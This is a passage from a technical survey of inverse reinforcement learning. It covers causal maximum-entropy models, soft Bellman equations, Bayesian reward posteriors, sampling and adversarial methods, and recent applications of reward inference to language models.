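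### A defence of the 2008 form

Snoswell and colleagues agree that the original argument for the 2008 form was heuristic, but they derive the same formula rigorously. Let q(ξ) be the product of the transition probabilities along a trajectory. The 2008 form has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from q of all distributions over trajectories that match the average features. They conclude that the 2008 form agrees with the dynamics as closely as the features allow.

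The proof is sound, but "as closely as the features allow" still permits the model to change the odds of the shortcut from 50:50 to near certainty. An agent has no such freedom. If we allow only distributions that some policy can produce, each p(ξ) is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities cancel in the divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\ln\frac{\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid s_t)P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\Big]=\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\sum_t\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

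The right-hand side is the negative causal entropy. Minimising the divergence over all distributions therefore gives the 2008 form, while minimising it over only those a policy can achieve gives the causal model. Levine corrects the formula in the same way, by holding the dynamics fixed while fitting the policy.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues had already moved in this direction in 2009. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* described their 2008 treatment as approximate and proposed maximising entropy relative to the dynamics. The new recursion averages over next states inside the exponent, as the 2010 version does, but it averages Z, whereas the 2010 version averages ln Z.

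### The soft Bellman equations

To find the causal policy, we again attach a multiplier θ to the feature constraint and interpret r(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) as the reward. For fixed θ, the remaining problem is to choose the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\ln\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is the causal entropy. We can solve the problem backwards from the last step.

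1. In the last step, the policy at state s must maximise the sum over actions of π(a | s)[r(s, a) − ln π(a | s)], with probabilities that add up to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives π(a | s) = e^{r(s,a)} / Σ e^{r(s,a′)}, where the sum runs over all actions a′. The bracket then has the same value for every action, ln Σ e^{r(s,a′)}, so this is also the maximum. Call it V(s).
2. One step earlier, an action earns its immediate reward and leads to a random next state, which is worth V. The agent must choose before it learns which state it will reach, so the action is worth its reward plus the *average* of V over the next states. Call this Q(s, a).
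3. The choice at this step is the same problem as in step 1, with Q in place of r. Repeating the argument back to the start gives the whole policy.

The results are the soft Bellman equations, with V_T = 0 after the final step:

$$Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'),$$

$$V_t(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)},\qquad \ln\pi_t(a\mid s)=Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s).$$

Replacing the log-sum-exp in the second line with a maximum gives the ordinary Bellman equations for an optimal agent. The log-sum-exp is close to the maximum when one action is much better than the rest. If there are two actions and both have value 1, the log-sum-exp is 1 + ln 2, because the entropy term adds ln 2 when two actions are equally good.

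In RiskyPath, the safe route has Q = 1 and the shortcut has Q = ½(1) + ½(−100) = −49.5. The causal model therefore gives the shortcut a probability of about e^{−50.5}, or 10⁻²². The 2008 form replaces the average with a second log-sum-exp:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\ln\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')}.$$

This makes the shortcut worth ln(½e¹ + ½e^{−100}), or 0.31. The good outcome dominates the sum, so the 50% risk lowers the value by only ln 2. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey interpret this as an agent that chooses its next state in exchange for a penalty of ln P.

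Averaging V assumes that the agent is neutral towards risk in reward. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, ask whether a risk-sensitive model would describe human experts better. If a demonstrator enjoys gambling, the rewards inferred with the causal model would be misleading, because the model can explain the gambles only through rewards. Still, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that maximum causal entropy is almost equivalent to the standard econometric model of sequential choices, under that model's usual assumptions about influences that the researcher cannot observe.

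### Fitting the weights

The gradient for θ is still the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. To compute the expected counts, an algorithm solves the soft Bellman equations backwards and then runs the resulting policy forwards through the true dynamics, recording how often the policy visits each state and takes each action.

The algorithm in the 2008 paper also uses the true dynamics in its forward pass, which conflicts with the paper's formula. In RiskyPath, the forward pass would count the bad outcome on one trip in six, while the formula gives it a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Snoswell and colleagues attribute the algorithm's approximate gradients to its heuristic treatment of random dynamics. Their exact version follows the 2008 formula throughout, so it removes this inconsistency but still underestimates the probability of bad outcomes.

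Averaging over next states need not make the computation slower. McPherson and colleagues use causal likelihoods to infer which states and actions a demonstrator avoids, and their computation time grows with the numbers of states and actions at the same rate as in the earlier method for deterministic worlds. The algorithm requires known dynamics, and the table of values grows quickly if a task depends on history.

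### The likelihood of a single demonstration

Under the causal model, the log-probability of a demonstration is the sum of Q − V over its steps, plus the log-probabilities of its transitions. The transition terms cancel when we compare candidates. Substituting the definition of Q into the rest gives

$$\sum_t\ln\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-V_0(s_0)+\sum_t\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t\big]-V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\Big).$$

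Most of the V terms cancel in pairs, as in a telescoping sum. The last sum compares the average value of the next state with the value of the state the agent reached, so it is positive if the agent was unlucky and negative if it was lucky.

If the dynamics are deterministic, the agent always reaches the expected state, so the luck term is zero and the probability of a trajectory is e^{total reward}/e^{V₀(s₀)}. This is the exponential model for deterministic worlds, with Z = e^{V₀(s₀)}, so the soft Bellman equations are the taxi model's backward pass written in logarithms. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also notes that the 2008 and 2010 models are identical in this case.

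In a random environment, the luck term is zero only on average. Gleave and Toyer drop it to show that matching features and maximising likelihood give the same θ. They note that dropping it is valid for the demonstrator's true distribution of trajectories but only approximate for a finite sample.

Leaving out the luck term can cause a large error. If we record one trip in RiskyPath where the agent takes the shortcut and succeeds, the total reward is 1 and V₀ is almost exactly 1, so the formula without the luck term gives a log-probability of 0, or a probability of 1. The luck term is −49.5 − 1 = −50.5, and adding it gives the correct probability of about 10⁻²². For a trip with the bad outcome, the formula without the luck term gives −101, and the luck term adds 50.5. The two errors cancel only if we average over equal numbers of good and bad outcomes.

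Feature matching can fail outright for the same reason. Suppose one action leads into water with probability 1/2 and another with probability 1/4. In four demonstrations, the agent takes each action twice and ends up in water three times. Choosing the actions equally often suggests that the agent doesn't care about water, and maximum likelihood gives water a weight of zero. But the demonstrations average 0.75 water tiles per trip, and no policy has an expected value above 0.5, so no weight can match the observed average.

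Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey avoid this problem by using the known dynamics to compute the observed averages as well as the model's. This means estimating how often the demonstrator chose each action, then calculating where those actions would lead on average. A footnote in the 2008 paper sketches a similar remedy, which is to fit the model to the raw averages, run the resulting policy in the known environment to improve the averages, and fit again. With only a few demonstrations, scoring the actions directly is simpler and keeps all the information about the agent's choices.

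### Tests of the causal model

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested both kinds of model on the failed demonstration described earlier, in which wind stops the agent from completing its task. They used 15-step episodes with a slip probability of 1/32, and fixed the probability of satisfying each candidate task at 0.9. They compared the true task with two of its parts, "avoid lava" and "eventually recharge", and with a trivial task that every trajectory satisfies, under which the agent acts at random.

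The causal model made the true task more than three times as likely as any of the alternatives. The non-causal model, from the 2017 paper on task specifications, gave these log-likelihoods relative to the trivial task:

| Candidate | Relative log-likelihood | Likelihood compared with random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −2.83 | 0.059 |
| Eventually recharge | −3.16 | 0.042 |
| True task | −3.17 | 0.042 |

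The non-causal model ranked the true task last, though only about 1% behind "eventually recharge". More seriously, it rated random behaviour about 24 times as likely as an attempt at the true task. The causal model can count each sensible attempt as evidence for the task, including the agent's corrections after a slip. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia explain that the non-causal model discounts the possibility of slipping and so does not predict such corrections.

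This single demonstration with four hand-picked candidates illustrates the fault but doesn't show how often it matters. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey ran a broader comparison on a pursuit game. Three agents moved around a 4×4 grid, each with a fixed probability, between 0.2 and 1, that an attempted move would succeed. Each agent also liked or disliked sharing a tile with each of the others. The models used five 40-step trajectories to predict the actions in a sixth.

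Across six versions of the game, the causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better than a model with the log-sum-exp over next states. The agents followed optimal policies with randomly chosen planning horizons, so the data did not come from the causal model itself. Some of their behaviour was fairly complicated. In some versions, one evader helped the pursuer corner a more desirable evader in order to be spared.

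The same paper used the causal model to recover a reward for helicopter hovering from five noisy flights in a simulator. A controller optimised for the recovered reward outperformed the demonstrations under the true cost function. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no optimal flight under any cost function matched the features of the imperfect demonstrations.

Another experiment concerned a mechanic who cannot see which part of a car has failed and learns more from each test or repair. The model conditions each action on the observations so far, and the unknown objective weighs the owner's cost, the mechanic's profit and the time required. The model predicted the mechanic's actions better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data.

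McPherson and colleagues tested their method on 100 simulated demonstrations in a gridworld where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random other direction. The demonstrator wanted a short path, and the algorithm had to infer which states and actions were off limits. The observed actions are more probable if the agent had fewer permitted alternatives, so the algorithm adds one constraint at a time, choosing the one that most reduces V at the starting state without ruling out any demonstration. After five rounds it had recovered the true constraints, but the sixth constraint it added was wrong, so the method needs a good rule for when to stop.

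### When the simpler model is good enough

Using the 2008 form has no disadvantage when each action has only one possible outcome. Road networks nearly meet this condition, at least for choosing a route, and the Pittsburgh results do not depend on how the model handles randomness.

With a little randomness, the error depends on how much the possible outcomes differ in value. Suppose an agent walks past lava and slips into it with probability 1/32 at each step. The two models subtract these amounts from the value of each step:

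| Cost of slipping into lava | Causal model | 2008 form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.032 |

When the lava penalty is 1, the two models make nearly the same predictions. Above that, the causal model's penalty for a step beside the lava keeps growing, while the 2008 model's never exceeds −ln(31/32), or about 0.032. Suppose a demonstrator takes a detour with a penalty of 5 to avoid four steps beside the lava. Under the causal model, the detour is worthwhile if the lava penalty is more than about 40. Under the 2008 model, the total penalty for the four steps never exceeds 0.13, so no lava penalty can explain the detour. The simpler model is therefore justified only when slips are unlikely and have small consequences. In the safety problems where people most want to infer an objective, the consequences are often large.

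Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia also accept non-causal maximum entropy for agents with *open-loop* policies, which commit to a sequence of actions in advance. But the 2008 form has the same problem even for these agents. RiskyPath involves only one decision, so an open-loop agent faces the same choice there and should still judge the shortcut by its expected reward of −49.5.

The simpler model is also more practical, because the causal one needs the transition probabilities, which are often unknown. Gleave and Toyer explain that popular methods for large environments, such as guided cost learning, avoid this requirement by assuming deterministic dynamics and learning from sampled trajectories. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward plus the entropy of its actions, which is the causal model, but writes the likelihood in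 the 2008 form. The two models agree when the dynamics are deterministic, but when the dynamics are substantially random, the 2008 likelihood describes a more optimistic agent than the one the paper assumes.

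## How is the most probable reward function found, and what does it cost?

Given a likelihood, Bayes' rule can rank reward functions. Reward weights vary continuously, so an algorithm can try only some of the infinitely many candidates. Evaluating each one takes a lot of computation, because the likelihood depends on how an agent with that reward would behave.

### A posterior over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the optimal action value Q*(s, a; R). This is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. They assume that the demonstrator chooses actions with probability

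$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a';R)}}.$$

The likelihood of the demonstrations is the product of these probabilities over all recorded steps. The *rationality coefficient* β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. If two actions differ in value by 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time when β = 1 and 99.3% when β = 5.

This is the action-based model from the taxi study, so it has the same label bias. But it handles random dynamics well, because Q* averages over the outcomes of each action, as the causal model does.

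Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior if nothing is known about the rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero if most states probably carry no reward. In a test on adventure games, they used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states because, for example, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. This prior gave more accurate rewards than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

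Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, explores the posterior with a random walk:

1. Pick a random reward vector from a grid and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward vector.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal for it. If not, update the policy, which usually takes only a few steps because the new policy resembles the old one.
4. Move to the proposed vector with probability min(1, ratio of the two posteriors). Otherwise stay.
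5. Return to step 2, and average the vectors visited.

In the long run, the walk visits each reward vector in proportion to its posterior probability. It uses only ratios of posteriors, so it doesn't have to sum over all candidates.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior and N states, the walk comes close to the posterior in a number of steps proportional to N². The proof assumes rewards no larger than about 1/N. They justify this by noting that rescaling rewards does not change the optimal policy, but shrinking the rewards while β stays fixed makes the modelled agent more random, which changes the posterior. The guarantee is much weaker than the N² bound suggests, because for rewards of fixed size the bound grows exponentially with N, and the proof also drops the denominator of the likelihood, which varies with the reward.

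### The mean or the peak?

Ramachandran and Amir recommend the posterior mean instead of the MAP estimate. The mean has the smallest expected squared error, and the policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the highest expected value under the posterior. This is because a fixed policy's total reward is linear in R, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward.

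Suppose an agent values one of three rooms, with posterior probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for rooms 1, 2 and 3, and a robot has time to visit either room 1 or both of the others. If the robot plans with the MAP estimate, it visits room 1 and has a 40% chance of reaching the valued room. It would have a 60% chance if it planned with the mean reward, because it would visit rooms 2 and 3.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the posterior mean averages over rewards that do not fit the behaviour. Their example is a row of five states with a discount factor of 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. The other always leads to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and zero in between, so the best policy always chooses the first action.

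The learner sees this optimal action in every state, knows the three middle rewards, and has to estimate the other two, which lie between 0 and 1. The optimal policy for the posterior mean chooses the wrong action in the leftmost state. With a uniform prior, the policy for the posterior mean is wrong in two states. The MAP estimate gives the correct policy in both cases.

If an agent that tries to walk off either end stays put, always moving right is optimal only when the left reward is below about 26% of the right one, which is true of only 13% of the possible pairs of rewards. The likelihood makes the other 87% less probable but never rules them out, so they pull the mean towards the middle of the range. If the likelihood did rule them out, the mean would give the correct policy too, because the rewards that make a given policy optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, and any average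 of those rewards satisfies the same inequalities.

Choi and Kim's Gaussian priors also favour the MAP estimate. They centre the priors on the true rewards, 0.1 and 1, with a variance of 1. Restricting the rewards to between 0 and 1 leaves the priors' peaks at the true values but moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54.

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about the demonstrator. If the demonstrator makes random errors at the rate the likelihood assumes, the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward is the best choice in expectation, even where it departs from the demonstrated actions. Choi and Kim assume an optimal demonstrator, in which case any departure is a mistake that arises because the likelihood allows for errors.

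Another weakness of the MAP estimate is that, when weights are continuous, it depends on how we write them. Each exact value has probability zero, so the estimate is the point of highest probability *density*, and that point can change when we rewrite the weights. If a lava penalty c has posterior density e^{−c}, the peak is at c = 0. If we describe the same posterior in terms of ln c, the density is c·e^{−c} and the peak is at c = 1.

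### Climbing to the peak

Choi and Kim search for the MAP estimate by gradient ascent on ln P(X | R) + ln P(R). The gradient of Q*(s, a) with respect to one state's reward is the expected discounted number of visits to that state after the agent takes action a. A gradient step therefore raises the rewards that the agent collects after the demonstrated actions and lowers those it would have collected after the alternatives.

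Each step requires the optimal policy for the current reward, but nearby rewards often have the same optimal policy. The algorithm therefore stores every policy it computes, together with the inequalities that define the region of rewards where that policy is optimal. It plans again only when a step lands outside all the stored regions. This made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

The experiments compared the MAP estimate with the sampled mean in gridworlds, using ten demonstrations of 50 steps. The true reward weights came from a Gaussian distribution, which was also one of the two priors. "Value lost" is how much worse the learned policy does than the demonstrator's under the true reward.

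| Prior | Tiles | Weights | Weight error, mean | Weight error, MAP | Value lost, mean | Value lost, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24×24 | 36 | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| Uniform | 24×24 | 144 | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Uniform | 32×32 | 64 | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| Uniform | 32×32 | 256 | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| Gaussian | 24×24 | 36 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
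| Gaussian | 24×24 | 144 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian | 32×32 | 64 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian | 32×32 | 256 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Choi and Kim's conclusion that MAP was consistently better on both measures holds only with the Gaussian prior. With the uniform prior, the posterior mean was closer to the true weights in all four cases, as Ramachandran and Amir's argument predicts, and in one of them it also lost less value. MAP's slightly smaller weight error under the correct prior is odd, because an exact posterior mean should have the smallest squared error on average. Either the random walk had not converged or the likelihood was wrong for a demonstrator that never errs.

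The prior mattered more than the choice between the posterior mean and the MAP estimate. In the smallest gridworld, replacing a uniform prior with the correct Gaussian one reduced the weight error of the maximum-entropy likelihood from 6.05 to 0.83, but the correct prior is rarely known in real problems. Accurate weights also did not guarantee good behaviour. In the same gridworld, maximum margin planning had a weight error of only 0.85 but lost 10.74 in value.

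MAP's clearer advantage is speed. The random walk needed many more iterations, each of which required solving a planning problem. The gradient method handled problems with 576 and 1,024 weights, sizes for which Choi and Kim report no random-walk results.

Another test used a car race with 3,150 states, in which a fast driver gives the goal a weight of 1 and high speed a weight of 0.1. The MAP estimate of the speed weight was 0.29, and the posterior mean was 0.32. Both estimates also included a penalty of about 0.2 for leaving the track, which was not in the driver's reward function. Although the two sets of weights were nearly identical, the MAP policy reached the goal in 24.8 steps and the policy for the mean took 33.0, compared with 20.4 for the driver.

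### Older algorithms as MAP estimates

Choi and Kim show that several earlier algorithms maximise βf(X; R) + ln P(R), where f measures how well the reward R fits the demonstrations X.

| Algorithm | Score f | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, from sampled trajectories | Demonstrator's value minus the optimal value | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss term | The same difference, or its square | Gaussian |
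| Game-theoretic apprenticeship learning | The learner's smallest advantage on any feature | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared difference between the two policies | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy | Log-likelihood under the maximum-entropy model | Uniform |

The table makes the hidden assumptions easy to compare, but most of its scores are not log-likelihoods. The probabilities of all possible demonstrations must sum to one for every reward, and e^{βf} does not guarantee this. Under Ng and Russell's score, the all-zero reward gets the best possible score, zero, because the demonstrator's value and the optimal value are both zero. A uniform prior does not exclude this reward.

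### What a prior does to the weights

A Gaussian prior centred on zero gives the squared penalty from *Navigate Like a Cabbie*. A Laplace prior gives an absolute penalty, which subtracts a multiple of each weight's absolute value from the log-likelihood. The squared penalty pushes large weights strongly toward zero but barely affects small ones. The absolute penalty pushes equally hard on weights of every size, so it can set a weight to exactly zero.

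The absolute penalty also follows from doubt about the demonstrator's averages, as Dudík and Schapire (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Distribution Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, explain. The average of a few demonstrations rarely equals the demonstrator's long-run average, so matching it exactly fits noise. Suppose we require only that each expected feature count lie within b of the observed average:

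$$\big|\,\tilde f_j-\mathbb{E}_P[f_j]\,\big|\le b.$$

If the expected count lies strictly inside this interval, the constraint has no effect and its multiplier θⱼ is zero. Otherwise the count sits at one end of the interval, and

$$\tilde f_j-\mathbb{E}_P[f_j]=b\cdot\text{sign}(\theta_j).$$

The left-hand side is the gradient of the log-likelihood and the right-hand side is the gradient of b|θⱼ|, so the solution maximises ℓ(θ) − b Σ|θⱼ|, the log-likelihood with a Laplace penalty. If we replace the interval with a penalty on the squared mismatch, the same argument gives a Gaussian penalty, (c/2) Σθⱼ².

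The water example from the deterministic model shows the difference. With no preference, the expected count is one tile.

| Observed average | No prior | Laplace, b = 0.1 | Gaussian, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 tiles | −0.075 | 0 | −0.065 |
| 0.5 tiles | −0.83 | −0.64 | −0.70 |
| 0 tiles | −∞ | −2.4 | −1.8 |

Both priors keep the weight finite, even for a demonstrator that never enters water. When the average is 0.95, only the Laplace prior gives an estimate of no preference.

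Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, work out how wide the interval should be. For n features between 0 and 1 and m independent samples, the true averages all lie within

$$b=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2n/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of the observed ones with probability at least 1 − δ. With 22 features and 95% confidence, b is 0.018 for 10,000 demonstrations and 0.18 for 100. For five demonstrations it is 0.82, which is most of the possible range, so almost every weight would be zero.

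This penalty has the form of a Laplace prior, but it is not a prior in the strict sense because its strength depends on how much data is collected. Since ℓ is an average over demonstrations, the corresponding prior has a penalty of m·b per unit of weight, which grows with the square root of m.

### A planning problem for every guess

The modelled agent's policy depends on the reward, so each time the search tries a new reward, it has to call a *planner*, a procedure that computes the policy for a given reward.

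In the 8×8 gridworld, suppose the reward has one weight for each of the four special colours and an episode lasts 15 steps. One backward pass of the soft Bellman equations covers 64 tiles, 4 moves, 2 outcomes per move and 15 steps, which takes 7,680 multiplications. A grid with ten values per weight has 10,000 candidates, so trying them all takes 77 million multiplications. Gradient ascent also needs a forward pass, which doubles the multiplications per candidate but gives the slope for all four weights at once. 200 gradient steps take about 3 million multiplications.

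A computer does either in moments. But the taxi model has 22 weights, and a grid with ten values for each has 10²² candidates. In larger state spaces, even a single plan is impossible to compute exactly. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, and dividing each into ten levels gives 10¹⁴ states.

| Search | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | A finite pool and one plan per candidate | The exact posterior and MAP estimate within that pool |
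| Random walk | One posterior ratio per proposal, usually with a plan | The whole posterior in the long run, with no useful general limit on how long that takes |
| Gradient ascent | A differentiable posterior and one plan per step | The MAP estimate if the log-posterior is concave, otherwise a local peak |

The log-posterior is concave for the deterministic maximum-entropy model with linear rewards and a Gaussian or Laplace prior. It may not be concave for Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood, so Choi and Kim guarantee only a local maximum. In a random environment, the luck term in the causal likelihood can also make the log-posterior non-concave when there are few demonstrations.

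The random walk can take less computation if it moves through action values and converts them to rewards, as in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). This conversion takes one subtraction per state and action, whereas computing action values from a reward requires planning. The method scales better than PolicyWalk and also works in continuous state spaces. Even so, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the work that has scaled reward inference to real-world settings generally learns a single estimate rather than a posterior.

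An agent can also do the planning in advance. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, the agent practises reaching many goals before it sees any demonstration, so it then only has to infer which goal explains the demonstrated behaviour. The candidate objectives are therefore limited to those of the form "reach this state".

### Estimating the partition function from samples

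If an algorithm cannot sum over all trajectories, it can estimate the sum from a sample. Suppose it draws M trajectories from a known distribution q. Then

$$Z\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{e^{r(\xi_j)}}{q(\xi_j)},$$

where r(ξ) is the total reward of a trajectory. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that some trajectories are more likely to enter the sample than others. This is *importance sampling*. It needs no transition probabilities, because the algorithm can collect trajectories by acting in the real environment.

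The accuracy of the estimate depends on q. Suppose that, on the road with 20 junctions and 2²⁰ routes, one route has a reward of 0 and all others have −20. The true Z is about 1.002, and nearly all of it comes from the good route. A thousand routes drawn at random will almost certainly miss that route and give an estimate of 0.0022. If the demonstrator took the good route, its estimated probability is 1/0.0022, or about 460. A search that uses this estimate will keep raising the reward of routes it has never sampled.

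Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, met this problem in practice. With small batches, their objective frequently grew without bound until they added the demonstrations to the sample. Their main remedy was to improve q during the search:

1. Run the current controller on the robot and add the resulting trajectories to the sample.
2. Use the whole sample to estimate Z and update the reward.
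3. Improve the controller a little for the new reward, and return to step 1.

The controller gradually shifts toward trajectories that score highly under the current reward function, which contribute most to Z. The algorithm never solves a full planning problem between reward updates, and the reward function can be a neural network.

The researchers tested guided cost learning on a real robot with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. It placed a dish in a rack on every attempt, while an earlier method with a fixed sampling distribution always failed. In pouring almonds into a cup, guided cost learning succeeded 84.7% of the time and the earlier method 10%. However, when the researchers kept the learned reward and used it to train a new controller for a new cup position, the success rate fell to 34%, because the reward was accurate only near the sampled trajectories. They point out that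 one can keep the controller and discard the reward, which solves the robotics problem but leaves no inferred objective.

The method also shares the 2008 form's optimism about random outcomes.

### Training against a classifier

Adversarial methods avoid estimating Z explicitly. They train a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and train the learner's policy to produce behaviour that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's. The best-known early example is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from 2016.

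If the contest succeeds, the two behaviours become indistinguishable and an ordinary classifier outputs 1/2 everywhere. It then contains no information about what the demonstrator wants. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that GAIL does not try to recover a reward, and proposes a classifier that does. It has the form

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

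When D = 1/2, f(s, a) must equal ln π(a | s), so f remains informative after adversarial training ends. In the causal model, ln π is Q − V, which measures how much better an action is than the alternatives in that state. This difference depends on the dynamics as well as the reward. The 2017 method therefore splits f into a reward and a term for the difference in value between successive states, in the hope that the reward will remain valid if the dynamics change.

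Like the controller in guided cost learning, the policy in these methods generates samples from the region where the current reward is high. But Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, describe the training as unstable and sensitive to its settings. They left the 2017 method out of their imitation results because it performed poorly even after much tuning.

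### Updating the reward and the policy together

Zeng and colleagues return to maximising the likelihood of the causal model. Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy once and taking one gradient step on the reward. The gradient step compares one demonstration with one trajectory from the current policy, which is not yet optimal for the current reward. The reward must therefore change slowly enough for the policy to keep up, which limits the resulting error.

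After K rounds, the average squared gradient provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The method converges to the global maximum for linear rewards, but for neural network rewards it converges only to a point where the gradient is zero. The proof assumes that each round evaluates the current policy exactly. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) points out that the version used in the experiments approximates this step and therefore has no convergence guarantee.

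In the experiments, each method learned from one demonstration by the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The baselines included IQ-Learn, which learns soft action values directly and derives the reward from them, and f-IRL, which matches the states that the demonstrator visits. In a second test, the researchers inferred a reward from one version of the robot and used it to train a disabled version.

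| Method | Imitation score | Score of the disabled robot |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 1,154 | – |
| IQ-Learn | 4,363 | −1 |
| Adversarial method from 2017 | – | 130 |
| f-IRL | 4,572 | 156 |
| Zeng and colleagues, reward on states only | 4,675 | 188 |
| Demonstrator, or training on the true reward | 5,926 | 320 |

IQ-Learn imitated the robot fairly well, but its reward was useless for the disabled version. Good imitation is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right reward. The best inferred reward achieved 59% of the score available with the true one.

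Later work tries to make these updates more stable or avoid them. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) limits each change to the reward so that the likelihood never falls if the policy is exact. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) argues that even the alternating scheme is slow and unstable, and proposes recovering values and rewards in sequence, without a loop between reward and policy.

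### Language models

Most of these methods were developed in robotics, but much of the work from 2025 and 2026 applies them to language models. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Adding a token has only one possible outcome, so the dynamics are known and deterministic, and the causal and non-causal likelihoods are the same. The methods are still difficult to apply because there are so many possible texts.

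The usual way to learn from example answers is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict each next token. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that this is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, so a fine-tuned model already contains a reward for every token. The soft Bellman equations make this easy to see. With deterministic dynamics,

$$\ln\pi(a\mid s)=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s).$$

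If we set r(s, a) = ln π(a | s), then V is zero everywhere and the equation holds. Any language model is therefore the maximum-entropy agent for its own log-probabilities. Li and colleagues measure this reward relative to a baseline and use it for further reinforcement learning. The resulting models beat the original fine-tuned models on instruction-following tests. By itself, though, the reward only restates the policy, so it explains the examples perfectly but gives little information about what their writers wanted.

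Inferring more than this requires extra assumptions about the agent or the reward. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) looks for the reward whose optimal policy makes the example answers most likely, but penalises that policy for moving away from a reference model. The reference model replaces the uniform distribution in the maximum-entropy model, so the reward only has to account for how the examples differ from ordinary text. The method otherwise has the same structure as Zeng and colleagues', with an inner problem that optimises the policy and an outer one that optimises the reward.

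Other projects use adversarial training because a fixed reward model becomes unreliable when the policy's writing no longer resembles the text it was trained on. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), the only reward is a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is a reference sample. Reasoning can develop without examples of reasoning. *rePIRL* (2026) instead infers rewards for the individual steps of a solution. These projects mainly aim to improve answers, which doesn't test whether the inferred reward is correct.

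Restricting the candidate rewards is a more direct way to get one that people can check. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) limits the reward to a small set of named response features chosen by the user, and applies it to prompts that call for different answers for different audiences. As with Abbeel and Ng's weighted features, the reward cannot express anything the features leave out. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) writes rewards as computer programs. Programs have no gradient, so a language model proposes changes and an evolutionary search keeps the better ones. Policies trained on the resulting rewards performed well in simulated robotics and in controlling Android apps.

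*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) returns to inferring a posterior distribution, here over the reward that a language model appears to follow. It narrows this distribution as more evidence comes in and uses the remaining uncertainty to flag inputs on which the inferred reward is unreliable.

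## What is the likelihood when the objective is a yes-or-no task?

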